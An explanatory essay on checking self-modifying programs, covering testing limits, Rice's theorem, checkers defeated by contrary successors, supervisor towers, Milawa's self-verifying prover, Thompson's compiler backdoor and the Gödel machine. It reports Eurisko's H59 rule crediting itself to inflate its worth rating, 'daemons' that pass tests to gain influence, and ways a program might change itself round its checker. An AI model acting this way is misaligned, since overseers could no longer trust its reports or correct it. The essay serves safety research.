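*Another take on agent foundations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a program that keeps improving itself needs "zero-shot reasoning", the ability to get something new and complicated right at the first attempt and to be justifiably confident of it. People can do this in mathematics, especially when software checks their proofs, but in most other fields they need a few rounds of trial and error.

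One commenter doubted that a program must get a change to itself right the first time. The program can copy itself, change the copy, and test it on problems where the change should help or might do harm. The commenter thought they could safely improve a human being if they had a tool they understood reasonably well and could test changes before committing to them. They argued that this should be easier for an AI, because it can experiment on copies of itself.

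The commenter also thought that most mistakes would make a program somewhat worse at its job without making it dangerous. OpenAI trained a team of game-playing programs with a bug that penalised them for reaching level 25, and they still played well. A program with a fault like that would be competent enough to detect the drop in performance and undo the change, so it could even evaluate some changes after making them.

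This argument assumes that the fault will do only limited damage before anyone notices it, and that the part of the program that detects faults will still work after the change.

### Faults that appear after the change

Another commenter asked whether the second assumption would hold for changes to the way a program evaluates its own changes. The commenter's example was Eurisko, the early program in which one rule took credit for other rules' discoveries. Eurisko could give itself what the commenter called "cancer", and its programmer had to notice that it had died and restart it.

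The same commenter described a subtler case, in which an AI considers a change that it thinks will affect only its actions. It expects that if the change has bad results, its future self will be disappointed and correct the problem. But the change also alters what the future self finds disappointing, so it never makes the correction. The scheduler similarly lost its ability to catch a mistake when it adopted the 20-week checker.

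The defender of testing replied that a generally intelligent program would recognise such a change as a threat to its ability to fix mistakes and take extra care. The critic thought that recognising these changes might require a complicated theory, and that a program might be able to change itself long before it had one. Nobody in the discussion had evidence to settle this.

*Another take on agent foundations* also gives an example of how careful people can be overconfident. A plan has 20 parts, all of which must work, and its makers believe that each has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, which gives the whole plan a 98 per cent chance. If three of the parts really have an 80 per cent chance, because of cases nobody considered, the true figure is about 50 per cent. In a plan with 100 parts and the same share of weak ones, it is about 3 per cent. Trials can reveal weak parts that people would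 miss even after thinking hard, but only if the inputs strain those parts, and the people who choose the inputs may have overlooked the same cases.

Tests are least informative about a program that behaves well because it is being tested. The participants discussed "daemons", parts of an AI that do their task well in order to gain influence and later use it for something else. A daemon would pass a test of its task. The defender of testing agreed that this worry was reasonable but doubted that formal reasoning would remove it, and recommended studying daemons directly.

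### What a passed trial is worth

The scheduler's checker can establish exactly which timetable the new planner makes for each week it tries, but it can only estimate how often the planner fails in other weeks. If the 200 weeks on file are a random sample of the weeks the clinic will face, then 200 faultless timetables give 95 per cent confidence that the planner fails in fewer than about 1.5 per cent of weeks, or one in 67. The clinic would need about 3,000 faultless trials to have the same confidence that the planner fails in fewer than one week in a thousand.

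These figures no longer apply if future weeks differ from past ones, for example because the clinic has hired more nurses. Gumbau Mezquita constructs an extreme case in which the possible inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Version *t* of a program handles every input up to *t* correctly and every later input wrongly, and the tester tries every input up to *t*. Each version passes all its tests but would fail on the next input. The next version fixes that failure when the tester adds that input, so it passes too. The test results always match those of a program that is correct on every input. Gumbau Mezquita does not suggest that this would happen by accident. The example shows that it is logically possible for a program to pass any number of tests and still fail on the next input.

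A trial also needs to cover abilities that nobody meant to change. Yampolskiy points out that general-purpose software may get better in one area and worse in another, which makes it hard to say whether a new version is an improvement. This problem is less likely in a narrow program such as the scheduler.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Running a program cannot settle some questions about it, even on a single input. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Computers have searched past 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> without finding one. Running the program would show that it stops, if it ever does, but no run, however long, can show that it never will.

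The *halting problem* is the problem of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it. Suppose that some program *H* could. Given the text of a program and an input, *H* would always answer "stops" or "runs forever", and would always be right. A programmer could then use *H* to write another program, *D*, which works as follows:

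1. *D* receives the text of a program.
2. It uses *H* to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the answer is "stops", *D* enters an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", *D* stops.

Given its own text as input, *D* runs forever if *H* predicts that it will stop, and stops if *H* predicts that it will run forever. *H* is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

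*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. The property must concern the results that the program computes, so the theorem doesn't cover whether a program's text is under 100 lines long, which is easy to decide.

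The proof shows that a general method for answering any such question would also solve the halting problem. Suppose the clinic had a tool that could always determine whether a planner is faultless, and that *G* is a planner known to be faultless. To find out whether a program *x* stops on input *w*, the clinic writes a new planner that runs *x* on *w*, discards the result, and then plans the week exactly as *G* does. If *x* stops, the new planner makes the same timetables as *G*, only later. If *x* never stops, the new planner never makes a timetable. Checking whether the new planner is faultless would therefore show whether *x* stops on *w*. No tool can determine this for every program and input, so the clinic can't have such a tool.

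A real clinic has a limited number of nurses and needs its timetable by a deadline, so a checker could in principle try every possible week. But if each of 30 nurses may or may not be available for each of 21 shifts, there are 2<sup>630</sup> possible weeks, or about 10<sup>190</sup>, which is far too many to try. Gumbau Mezquita makes the same point with chess, which has roughly 10<sup>44</sup> positions. He is answering a proposal by Melo and co-authors (2025) to avoid undecidability by building only AI systems that are certain to halt. He grants that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although it may take far too long. But checking a safety claim for all finite systems at once is again undecidable, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

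### A successor that does the opposite

Moser and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that a checker which always halts can't be both sound and complete for unrestricted programs. They chose a simple measure of quality, in which a program *p* has quality *J*(*p*) = 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and *J*(*p*) = 0 otherwise. Let the current program *p* output 0, so *J*(*p*) = 0, and let *V* be any checker that always halts.

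The proposed successor *q* contains the code of the checker. Given the input 0, it computes *V*(*p*, *q*), the checker's verdict on itself, and then acts against it:

| Verdict on *q* | Output of *q* | Quality of *q* | The checker's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | It accepted a program that is no better, so it is not sound |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejected a better program, so it is not complete |

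To obtain this verdict, *q* must refer to its own complete text. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist, despite the apparent circularity. For any mechanical way of transforming programs, at least one program behaves exactly like its transformed version. The transformation here takes a program *e* and returns a program that computes *V*(*p*, *e*) and does the opposite.

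Suppose the scheduler's checker simulates each successor for at most an hour and rejects any that has not finished. A successor of this contrary kind begins by running the checker on itself. That inner checker simulates the successor, which runs the checker again, and so on. The hour ends before the successor has made any timetables, so the checker rejects it. But if the successor ran for longer, its inner check would also reach the time limit and return a rejection. The successor would then make perfect timetables, so if speed doesn't count, the checker has rejected a good successor.

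The checker in this example errs on the side of caution, and the theorem allows a checker to do so every time. A sound checker, one that never accepts a bad successor, is therefore still possible, but it will sometimes reject an improvement. If a slow program counts as a bad one, the example no longer works, and Moser and colleagues show that a suitable search can meet its guarantees for a bounded score.

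The theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, as its authors acknowledge. They add an explicit method for constructing, for any given checker, a successor that defeats it. The construction works for any measure of quality that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. They also wrote their main proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

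Whoever builds such a successor needs the checker's code. Keeping the code secret makes the successor harder to build, but one still exists, and a proposer could gradually learn to predict the checker from its past verdicts. Giving the checker a memory doesn't help, since for every state of its memory there is some successor it misjudges. The theorem covers only fully automatic procedures, so it does not apply to a checker that consults a person, and it leaves open whether the person would judge better.

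### Searching for an improvement

A program may only need to find one good change in a list of proposals, not judge every possible successor. Moser and colleagues prove that this is also impossible to guarantee. Their *searcher* receives the current program and the code of a generator that produces a list of proposals, possibly an endless one. It must halt and return either a proposal from the list or "none found". Any proposal it returns must be an improvement, and it must return one whenever the list contains an improvement.

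The searcher fails on a list whose first entry is a program *q* that runs the searcher on this same list and outputs 0 if the searcher chooses *q*, and 1 otherwise. Every other entry is a copy of the current program. If the searcher chooses *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no improvement. Choosing a copy is no improvement either. If the searcher answers "none found", then *q* outputs 1, so the searcher has missed an improvement. The searcher fails even if it reads the generator's code in advance.

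### Checkers that toss coins

Randomness stopped the nested simulations in program games, and it might seem able to help here too, because a contrary successor cannot predict a coin toss. Moser and colleagues consider a checker that tosses coins and has at most a one in three chance of a wrong verdict on any pair of programs. Repeating the check and taking the majority verdict would make mistakes very rare, so such a checker would be nearly as good as a perfect one.

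A checker that tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time can't exist, because a program without coins could imitate it. If the checker halts however the coins fall, it can use only finitely many sequences of tosses on a given pair of programs. The imitator tries them all and calculates the probability that the checker accepts. With three tosses, for instance, there are eight equally likely sequences, and if six lead to acceptance, the probability is three quarters. The imitator accepts whenever the probability is at least one half. Since the checker is wrong at most a third of the time, the imitator is never wrong, which contradicts the theorem that no checker without coins can always be right. Moser and colleagues add that a result from 1956 covers checkers that halt with probability 1 but could run forever.

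### Supervisors above supervisors

If no simple checker is good enough, a second AI could supervise the first, a third could supervise the second, and so on. In his June 2026 preprint, Gumbau Mezquita argues that this never ends the regress. He represents self-modification by a function Φ that turns the number of any program into the number of its next version, so that program *x* becomes program Φ(*x*). He writes *P* for the set of safe behaviours. He assumes, among other things, that Φ is "disruptive", meaning that it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He also assumes that a program which never outputs anything is unsafe and stays unsafe.

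He first proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program *x*, whether

φ<sub>x</sub> is in *P* exactly when φ<sub>Φ(x)</sub> is in *P*.

No algorithm can always tell whether a change leaves a program's safety status as it was. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status is a property that some programs have and others lack. The argument then extends to a tower of supervisors, each of which can carry out any computation and modifies itself in a disruptive way. The argument's conclusion is that nobody can certify that any of these supervisors will stay reliable. An extra supervisor has the same problem as the one below it, so a finite tower has an uncertified supervisor at the top, and an infinite tower has no certified supervisor at any level.

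The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions, including disruption. But a designer can choose which changes a program may make, and if those changes never turn a safe program into an unsafe one, the theorem does not apply. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this and says that such a restriction gives up some capacity for improvement.

He also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. He makes supervisors so powerful because, he argues, a weaker one can watch only part of a general AI's behaviour, and whichever part that is, some harmful change will leave it untouched. But a program can carry out any computation without changing itself. A programming language's interpreter, for example, runs every program in that language while its own code stays the same. The theorem doesn't cover a tower with such a fixed program at the top.

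The conclusion about a particular supervisor also doesn't follow from the theorem about all programs. Undecidability is a property of infinite families of questions. Whether one particular supervisor will stay reliable is a single question with a definite answer, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. The difficulty is knowing which program is correct, which may be hard for a supervisor found by chance and easy for one designed to be simple to analyse.

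An example in the preprint illustrates this gap. Suppose that a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and that each change keeps the output for input 0 and deletes all the others. No algorithm can decide for every program whether this change will alter its safety status, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it was safe before the change. But someone who knows that the current program is safe can predict that its successor will be unsafe, because this change never produces a safe program. According to a corollary in the preprint, however, no algorithm could predict the successor's safety under the theorem's assumptions, even if it were given the fact that the current program is safe. The example meets those assumptions and contradicts the corollary.

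The preprint gives good reason to doubt a plan in which each supervisor may rewrite itself freely and the only safeguard is another supervisor of the same kind. It doesn't show that a designer who chooses the programs must face an endless regress.

### Programs that are easy to reason about

The standard reply to all these theorems is that nobody needs to judge every possible program. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all planners, but the behaviour of many particular planners is still easy to prove. For example, a loop that fills 21 shifts one at a time and moves on after each must end. Moser and colleagues likewise describe their theorems as worst-case results, which allow useful checkers for restricted kinds of programs.

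One way to reason about more complicated code is to sort a program's possible states into a small number of groups, then draw an arrow from one group to another wherever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from the starting group to a group that contains a bad state, no run of the program can reach a bad state. A finite diagram can thus cover infinitely many runs. The method can raise false alarms, because a path of arrows may combine steps that never occur together in a single run, but a false alarm only makes the checker reject a good program.

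A designer can also arrange the program so that nobody needs to know whether a successor would be faultless on its own. The clinic could have its scheduler run any new planner for at most five minutes, then use a short routine to check the timetable for faults. If the timetable has a fault or isn't ready, the scheduler uses the old planner's timetable instead. The clinic then gets timetables at least as free of faults as before, whatever the new planner does.

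This works because the routine can inspect a timetable before any nurse has to follow it. A new checker is harder to handle this way, because a mistake in one of its verdicts may show up only months later. The designer can still restrict the kinds of checker the scheduler may adopt, but each restriction also excludes some better checkers.

### Vingean reflection

Restrictions become a bigger drawback when a change is meant to make a program cleverer. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, repeats Yudkowsky's argument that a much weaker chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves in detail. If a beginner could predict every move the grandmaster would make, the beginner could play those moves and would be just as good.

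The same applies to a program and a cleverer successor. If the program could work out every action the successor would take, it could take those actions itself and would already be as clever. So it has to judge the successor in more general terms. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2015) called this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that authors cannot fully imagine the thoughts of characters more intelligent than themselves.

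Running the successor gets around this only for the situations in the trial, where the program can watch a copy act without being able to work out the actions itself. For example, the old planner might fail to find a faultless timetable for a difficult week, while a cleverer planner finds one. The checker can confirm that the timetable has no faults, since checking a timetable is much easier than finding one, so the old program has the successor's ability for that week. But most of the decisions that matter will arise in situations that nobody can yet describe, so the program can't set them as trial problems.

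Size is a further obstacle. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties agents face in reasoning about a world that contains them, notes that such an agent's models must fit inside the world they describe. The agent must also treat itself as a physical system whose parts can be modified and can work against each other. To simulate its successor's whole future, a program would need to simulate everything the successor might interact with, including the computer running the simulation.

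Marks responds by proposing smaller simulations. He is concerned with language models that can simulate many characters, some of which might pursue goals of their own. A simulation can be smaller by being less detailed, by including only some of a character's parts, or by ending sooner. He proposes evaluating simple versions and extrapolating to more capable ones, and claims only informal guarantees for this method. Extrapolation assumes that any fault that matters in a large simulation can be at least partly detected in a small one. The planner that leaves gaps whenever the clinic has more than thirty nurses would show no sign of this fault in any trial with thirty or fewer.

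In the chess example, a beginner can't say which moves the grandmaster will choose, but can use general reasoning to predict that she will probably open by advancing one of her two central pawns, gradually gain an advantage, and win. Watching her win a hundred games against beginners would be good evidence that she will win, but wouldn't make any single move predictable. Trials can likewise support general claims about a successor, as long as later situations resemble the ones in the trials.

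The general claim about a new checker would be that it accepts only changes that keep the timetables faultless. Past trials are weaker evidence for this, because the checker will have to judge drafts from planners cleverer than any whose drafts it has judged before, and the clinic may not understand those planners' methods. To be certain of the claim, someone would have to derive it from how the checker works.

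## Can a checker that never changes stop the regress?

The designers of a self-modifying program can put its checker where the program cannot change it. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, did something like this with Eurisko after one of the program's rules turned out to be inflating its own rating.

### Eurisko's protected layer

Eurisko searched for new ideas in fields such as set theory, chip design and a naval war game. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often been useful, try to generalise it". Lenat stored heuristics in the same format as the program's other concepts, so one heuristic could examine, alter or create another. Each heuristic had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000, which went up or down with its results and influenced which rules the program preferred.

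H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* (1983) that his group was excited but could not see what the rule was doing so well. They monitored it and found that whenever the program made a conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Deleting H59 would not have prevented another rule from doing the same. Ordinary safeguards would not have helped either, because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards. Lenat eventually locked a small part of the code, which he called a "meta-level", so that no rule could change it.

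As Lenat tells it, H59 put a false entry in a record that the ratings depended on, without rewriting the code that calculated them. A protected layer therefore has to guard the checker's records as well as its code. If the clinic sealed the scheduler's checker but let a new planner edit the 200 weeks on file, the planner could replace the hard weeks with easy ones.

Lenat had other evidence that some code is better left alone. He had stored Eurisko's control code in a form that the program could rewrite, and he reports that rewriting it "always resulted in bugs". Eurisko also discovered that a fast test for whether two things are the same object can sometimes replace a slower test for whether they have the same contents. It made this replacement in various parts of its own code, where a few of the changes were improvements but most were bugs. Eurisko also produced the heuristic that all machine-made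 heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

All this comes from Lenat's own account. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on LessWrong, said that nobody had ever reproduced his results. Lenat kept the source code private, but copies turned up in public archives in 2023, and Eurisko code was running again a year later. H59 is still a convincing example, because the trick is simple and would work in any program that lets its rules write to the record of their own successes.

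### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky agreed that sealing off the goal system had worked for Eurisko and thought it would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but he did not think it could work indefinitely. Eurisko could not predict the effects of changing its rating system, so it lost little by being unable to change it. A mature AI might understand the purpose of its goal system well enough to improve it, and sealing the system off would block those improvements as well as harmful changes.

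The rule Yudkowsky proposed instead, that an AI should leave its goal system alone until it can predict the results of changing it, has almost the same effect at first. But protected code kept Eurisko's goal system safe, while in his design the safeguard is the AI's knowledge, confirmed by its programmers, that such changes would probably turn out badly. He argued that this ban would loosen just when the AI needed more freedom, because the understanding it needed to improve the goal system would also let it foresee catastrophes. In the 2009 discussion of Eurisko, whose approach he regarded as ad hoc, he added that a Friendly AI needs precise self-modification, which requires a precise theory of the intelligence that makes the changes.

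When the ban loosens depends on how well the AI judges its own foresight. If the AI overestimates its foresight, the ban loosens too early, and the AI has to rely on the same faulty judgment to notice the mistake. A sealed checker avoids this problem. It would have kept the 20-week checker out of the scheduler even if nobody had foreseen the planner that leaves gaps, but it would also have kept out a more thorough checker that tried 400 weeks.

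The disagreement is therefore about whether a fixed check can stay useful to a program that keeps improving. A fixed set of trials probably can't, since cleverer planners will fail in ways the trials don't cover. A fixed proof checker is more likely to stay useful, because it only tests each step against fixed rules, so it can check proofs from a far cleverer program.

### Small checkers for untrusted programs

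Software for finding proofs is large and complicated, and it sometimes has bugs that make it report that it has proved things it hasn't. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes two ways to avoid relying on such software.

One approach is to have the software write out its proof so that a separate, simple program can check it. A theorem prover that does this meets the *de Bruijn criterion*. The prover itself can then be big, fast and even unreliable, because the checker will reject a faulty proof.

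The other way, which a system called LCF introduced, builds the checker into the prover. The programming language gives theorems their own type, and only the logic's rules of inference can create an object of that type. The rest of the prover can combine theorems freely but can't forge one. In HOL Light, a prover of this kind, the trusted part is only about 400 lines long.

George Necula applied the first idea to programs from strangers in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). A computer that runs someone else's code, which Necula calls the code consumer, publishes a safety policy, for example that the code may read and write only certain parts of memory. The code's producer sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer then does two things:

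1. It works out from the code and the policy a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the code is safe.
2. It checks that the proof it received is a valid proof of that statement.

The producer finds the proof, which is the hard part, and the consumer only has to check it. The consumer must itself derive the statement to be proved, because otherwise the producer could send a dangerous program with a valid proof about a harmless one. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

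A self-modifying program could treat its own drafts like code from an untrusted source. The scheduler's planner would attach to each draft a proof that the new version never leaves a shift empty when enough nurses are available, and a fixed checker would test the proof. The check would work the same way however clever or faulty the planner was. But "never leaves a shift empty" is much harder to prove than "never reads outside its own memory", and the proofs could be enormous if the checker accepts only very small proof steps.

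### Milawa

Long proofs give designers a reason to replace a simple checker with a more powerful one. Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, does this without requiring anyone to trust the new checker separately. It can prove theorems about programs, including its own checkers.

Davis calls the original checker Level 1. It accepts only the most basic steps. Davis and Moore (2009), in *A “Self-Verifying” Theorem Prover*, list its rules, which include the following two for formulas built from "or" (∨) and "not" (¬):

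- **Propositional schema:** ¬*A* ∨ *A* holds for any formula *A*.
- **Cut:** from *A* ∨ *B* and ¬*A* ∨ *C*, infer *B* ∨ *C*.

Suppose a proof has reached *A* ∨ *B* and needs *B* ∨ *A*. No single Level 1 rule swaps the two sides, so the proof first adds ¬*A* ∨ *A*. It then applies the cut rule with *A* in place of *C*, which gives *B* ∨ *A*. A more powerful checker could accept the swap as one step. This would be safe, because anyone who doubted a swap could write out the Level 1 steps.

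Milawa requires a proof of this kind of safety before it adopts a new checker. Leaving out some technical details, the statement to prove is

∀*x* [ New(*x*) → ∃*p* ( Level1(*p*) ∧ conclusion(*p*) = conclusion(*x*) ) ].

In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) says that a new checker has *fidelity* if, for every proof it accepts, Level 1 would accept some proof of the same conclusion. A command named "switch" installs the new checker only if the current checker has already accepted a proof that the new one has fidelity.

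Moore stresses in *Milawa* that Davis proves *p* exists. That is enough even if *p* would be too long for any computer to write down, so nobody has to produce *p* for each new theorem.

#### Eleven levels

Milawa has eleven levels. Level 2 adds rules such as regrouping, which turns (*A* ∨ *B*) ∨ *C* into *A* ∨ (*B* ∨ *C*). One regrouping takes eight steps in Level 1. Later levels can split a problem into cases and simplify formulas with libraries of earlier results. A single step at Level 11 may apply several of these methods in turn, so the Level 11 checker is a full theorem prover.

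Davis first worked out the argument for Milawa's fidelity in ACL2, an established theorem prover. The argument took about 2,700 definitions and 11,600 lemmas, or intermediate results. He used ACL2 only for planning, so the final result doesn't depend on it. He then had Milawa's most powerful prover, which nobody yet had reason to trust, find the proofs again. A faulty prover could wrongly accept a proof of its own fidelity, so he had software translate its proofs into steps that a trusted checker could test.

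Translating everything into Level 1 steps was impossible in practice. Even after Davis worked on shortening the proofs, the complete proof was well beyond the capacity of his computers. Much simpler facts can also have very large proofs. Davis and Myreen show Milawa's user interface proving that a list is always larger than any of its elements, where size means the number of ordered pairs used to store it. That proof takes up about 4.7 million pairs.

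The intermediate levels solved this problem. Level 1 checks a proof that Level 2 is faithful, Level 2 checks a shorter proof that Level 3 is faithful, and so on up to Level 11. Each level accepts proofs that leave out more than the previous level allowed.

Errors do not build up along this chain as they might in a succession of checkers that are each only probably right. Suppose that everything Level 1 can prove is true. Level 1 proves that Level 2 is faithful to it, so every theorem of Level 2 has a Level 1 proof. One of those theorems is that Level 3 is faithful to Level 1, so this is true as well, and the same reasoning continues to Level 11. Trusting Level 11 requires trusting only Level 1, because each claim refers directly to Level 1 and not just to the level below.

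#### Provability and truth

Fidelity guarantees that the new checker's theorems are provable in Level 1, but not that they are true. If Level 1's axioms contradicted each other, Level 1 could prove every statement. Every checker would then be faithful to it, including one that accepted everything. Milawa would install that checker after a valid proof of its fidelity.

A separate argument therefore has to show that Level 1 proves only truths, and Davis gives one in ordinary mathematics for people to read. Milawa does not prove that its own logic is sound, and by Löb's theorem no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own soundness.

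The question need not arise for Milawa, because each successor proves only what the original logic can prove. Level 11 can prove theorems whose Level 1 proofs would be impractically long, but Level 1 could in principle prove the same theorems from the same axioms and definitions.

### The software underneath

A checker is only as reliable as the software that runs it. Theorem provers usually run on a *runtime*, a program that executes code written in languages such as Lisp. Davis and Myreen note that the runtimes' source files total roughly 15 to 50 megabytes, while the critical part of a prover built like LCF is a few thousand lines at most. Users mostly assume that the runtime works.

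Davis and Myreen replaced this assumption with a proof. They wrote a small Lisp runtime, Jitawa, with 8,200 lines of machine code. They used another theorem prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa's logic proves only truths, that its 1,700-line core follows this logic, and that Jitawa executes the core correctly. From these results they proved that Milawa running on Jitawa will never report a false statement as proved. This final theorem allows the runtime to stop with an error message at any time, so a runtime that always stopped immediately would satisfy it too. They ruled this out by running Milawa through all eleven levels without an error.

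The work also tested the idea that people can verify a small program by reading it. Davis had written the core to be obviously correct, and many careful people had examined it, but the proof uncovered two bugs they had missed, both in the main text of his dissertation. One was a harmless omission from a table, and the other let the program accept badly formed definitions. Neither seems to have allowed a proof of anything false.

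The theorem still depends on HOL4, on a mathematical model of the processor, and on 200 lines of unverified C code that set up memory before Jitawa starts. HOL4 is itself a theorem prover, with a logic and runtime that need their own justification, so the regress partly continues. But a flaw in HOL4 would matter here only if it happened to hide a flaw in Milawa or Jitawa.

#### Thompson's compiler

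Reading a checker's source code can never reveal a fault that enters after the source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how someone could plant such a fault in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler translates source code into machine code, and the compiler is itself a program that needs compiling. Thompson described an attack in three steps:

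1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it inserts a back door that accepts a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting machine code, and restores the original source.

The source of both the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the installed compiler puts the back door into every new login program. Anyone who recompiles the compiler from the clean source uses the installed compiler, so the new compiler has the same fault. Thompson concluded that checking source code cannot protect people from untrusted software, and that similar tricks in an assembler or in a processor's microcode would be even harder to detect.

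The fault survives every replacement of the compiler, much as a weakness in the scheduler's checker might survive every replacement of its planner. It would be just as damaging to a self-modifying program with a fixed checker, because the program could keep the checker's source unchanged while a compiler added an instruction to accept certain drafts without proof. The theorem about Jitawa guards against most of this because it concerns the machine code itself, which no compiler translates afterwards, but the small C program around that code is still compiled.

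#### Comparing two compilers

David A. Wheeler developed *diverse double-compiling*, a test for Thompson's attack. He presented it in 2005 and extended it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The test requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler from elsewhere.

The tester first compiles the suspect's source with the second compiler. The result, *B*, probably has different machine code from the suspect, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way. But if neither compiler has a hidden fault, *B* and the suspect behave identically, because they are translations of the same source. The tester then compiles the source again with *B* to produce *C*. If the suspect was also produced by compiling that source with a fault-free version of itself, *C* and the suspect should match byte for byte. A hidden fault like Thompson's would make them differ.

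Wheeler found such a difference when he tried the method on a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. He also applied it successfully to GCC, a large, widely used C compiler. The compilers must always give the same output for the same input, or harmless differences such as the date could cause a mismatch.

The second compiler can have faults, as long as it translates this one source correctly and contains no trick that targets the suspect compiler. To fool the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in ways that agree, and the tester can make this harder by choosing an old or obscure second compiler. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source to check whether it is harmless.

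The same approach helps with hardware. Davis points out that no proof can guarantee that an actual computer will follow its instructions, since chips have design faults and even good ones suffer from wear and power surges. He recommends checking important proofs on several computers, preferably of different designs and from different factories. This makes an undetected error less likely, provided the machines don't share a flaw.

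### Specifications and ways round the checker

A perfect checker on a perfect machine can still accept a bad change if the specification leaves something out. A planner that gave one nurse every night shift for a year could provably meet the clinic's specification. More checking would not help, because the fault is in what the clinic asked for. Memory-safety policies avoid much of this problem by covering only a small part of what people want from a program.

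The program must also be unable to change itself except through the checker. Ensuring this takes care even in a small system like Milawa. A fidelity proof is about a mathematical function, but Milawa then runs a Lisp program with the same name. If a user could redefine that program after the proof, Milawa would be running an unverified checker. The core therefore keeps each Lisp program consistent with its mathematical definition and rejects attempts to redefine the core's own functions. A program with access to files, networks or the people who maintain it has many more possible ways to change itself without going through the checker, and a proof about the checker's code does not cover them.

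Under these conditions, a fixed proof checker reduces the need for nested simulation and, if it has no faults, is as reliable on the thousandth change as on the first. It may still have a fault, but the clinic takes that risk once rather than with each change. Justification then ends at a few thousand lines of code, a logic, a specification and a machine, which people can examine for as long as they like before the first change.

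With a fixed checker, the program can never adopt a change whose merits can't be proved in the original logic. Milawa's method can shorten proofs, but it can't justify a new axiom. If a successor needed a stronger theory to assess its own improvements, a fixed checker would have to reject them all.

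## Can a proof take the place of the simulation?

A fixed proof checker can judge changes to the rest of a program, but the program can never improve the checker. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, proposed a design without this restriction. His *Gödel machine* may rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making.

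### Proof and long series of changes

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a self-improving AI might have to make a million successive changes to its code without a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, a 90 per cent chance of doing so requires a risk of about one in ten million per change. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is that low would take about thirty million trials of each change, all without failure.

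Proofs fail differently from simulations. Suppose the clinic proves that its scheduler now fills every shift and that any change the scheduler accepts will preserve this property. By induction, the property holds after every later change. A false axiom or a faulty proof checker could still make the conclusion wrong, but the clinic takes that risk only once, as it does with a fixed checker. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, an online post introducing a paper on the subject, gives this as the reason for using something like proof. The aim is to avoid adding a significant new risk of catastrophe with each change, not to achieve absolute certainty.

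Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, distinguished deductive self-improvement, which preserves a fixed target with a probability close to 100 per cent, from probabilistic methods such as directed evolution, which don't. He warned that deductive self-improvement could also wipe out humanity if the programmers misunderstood the target they had chosen.

He and his co-authors did not expect an AI to prove that its plans would succeed. Nobody can tell by inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but inspection might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. They thought strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do might be possible, because its code runs on a chip whose behavior is almost perfectly predictable.

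Schmidhuber had another reason to prefer proof. If a program's success is the total reward it earns over its life, fully testing one way of behaving takes its whole life, leaving no time to try another. A proof about the outcome may take much less time.

### The parts of a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side. The *solver* does the machine's ordinary work and can be any program that does it tolerably well. The *proof searcher* looks for a change to the machine's code and a proof that the change is worthwhile. *Gödel Machines* calls all this software, including the proof searcher, *p*, and calls the program that would carry out the proposed change *switchprog*.

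The machine's goal is a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each situation. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present time *t* until the end of its life at time *T*:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E<sub>μ</sub>[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ].

Here *s* is the machine's state (everything in its memory), *Env* is the state of the outside world, and *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*. E<sub>μ</sub> is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities under μ, a description of how the world responds. The machine may not know μ, but its axioms limit what μ could be.

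The proof searcher starts from six kinds of axioms. For the clinic's scheduler they might include the following:

| Axioms about | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the computer's memory |
| Rewards | A faultless weekly timetable earns one point, and an hour of computing costs a hundredth of a point |
| Environment | Which staff lists the clinic may send, and how likely they are |
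| Uncertainty and text | The usual laws of arithmetic, probability and strings of symbols |
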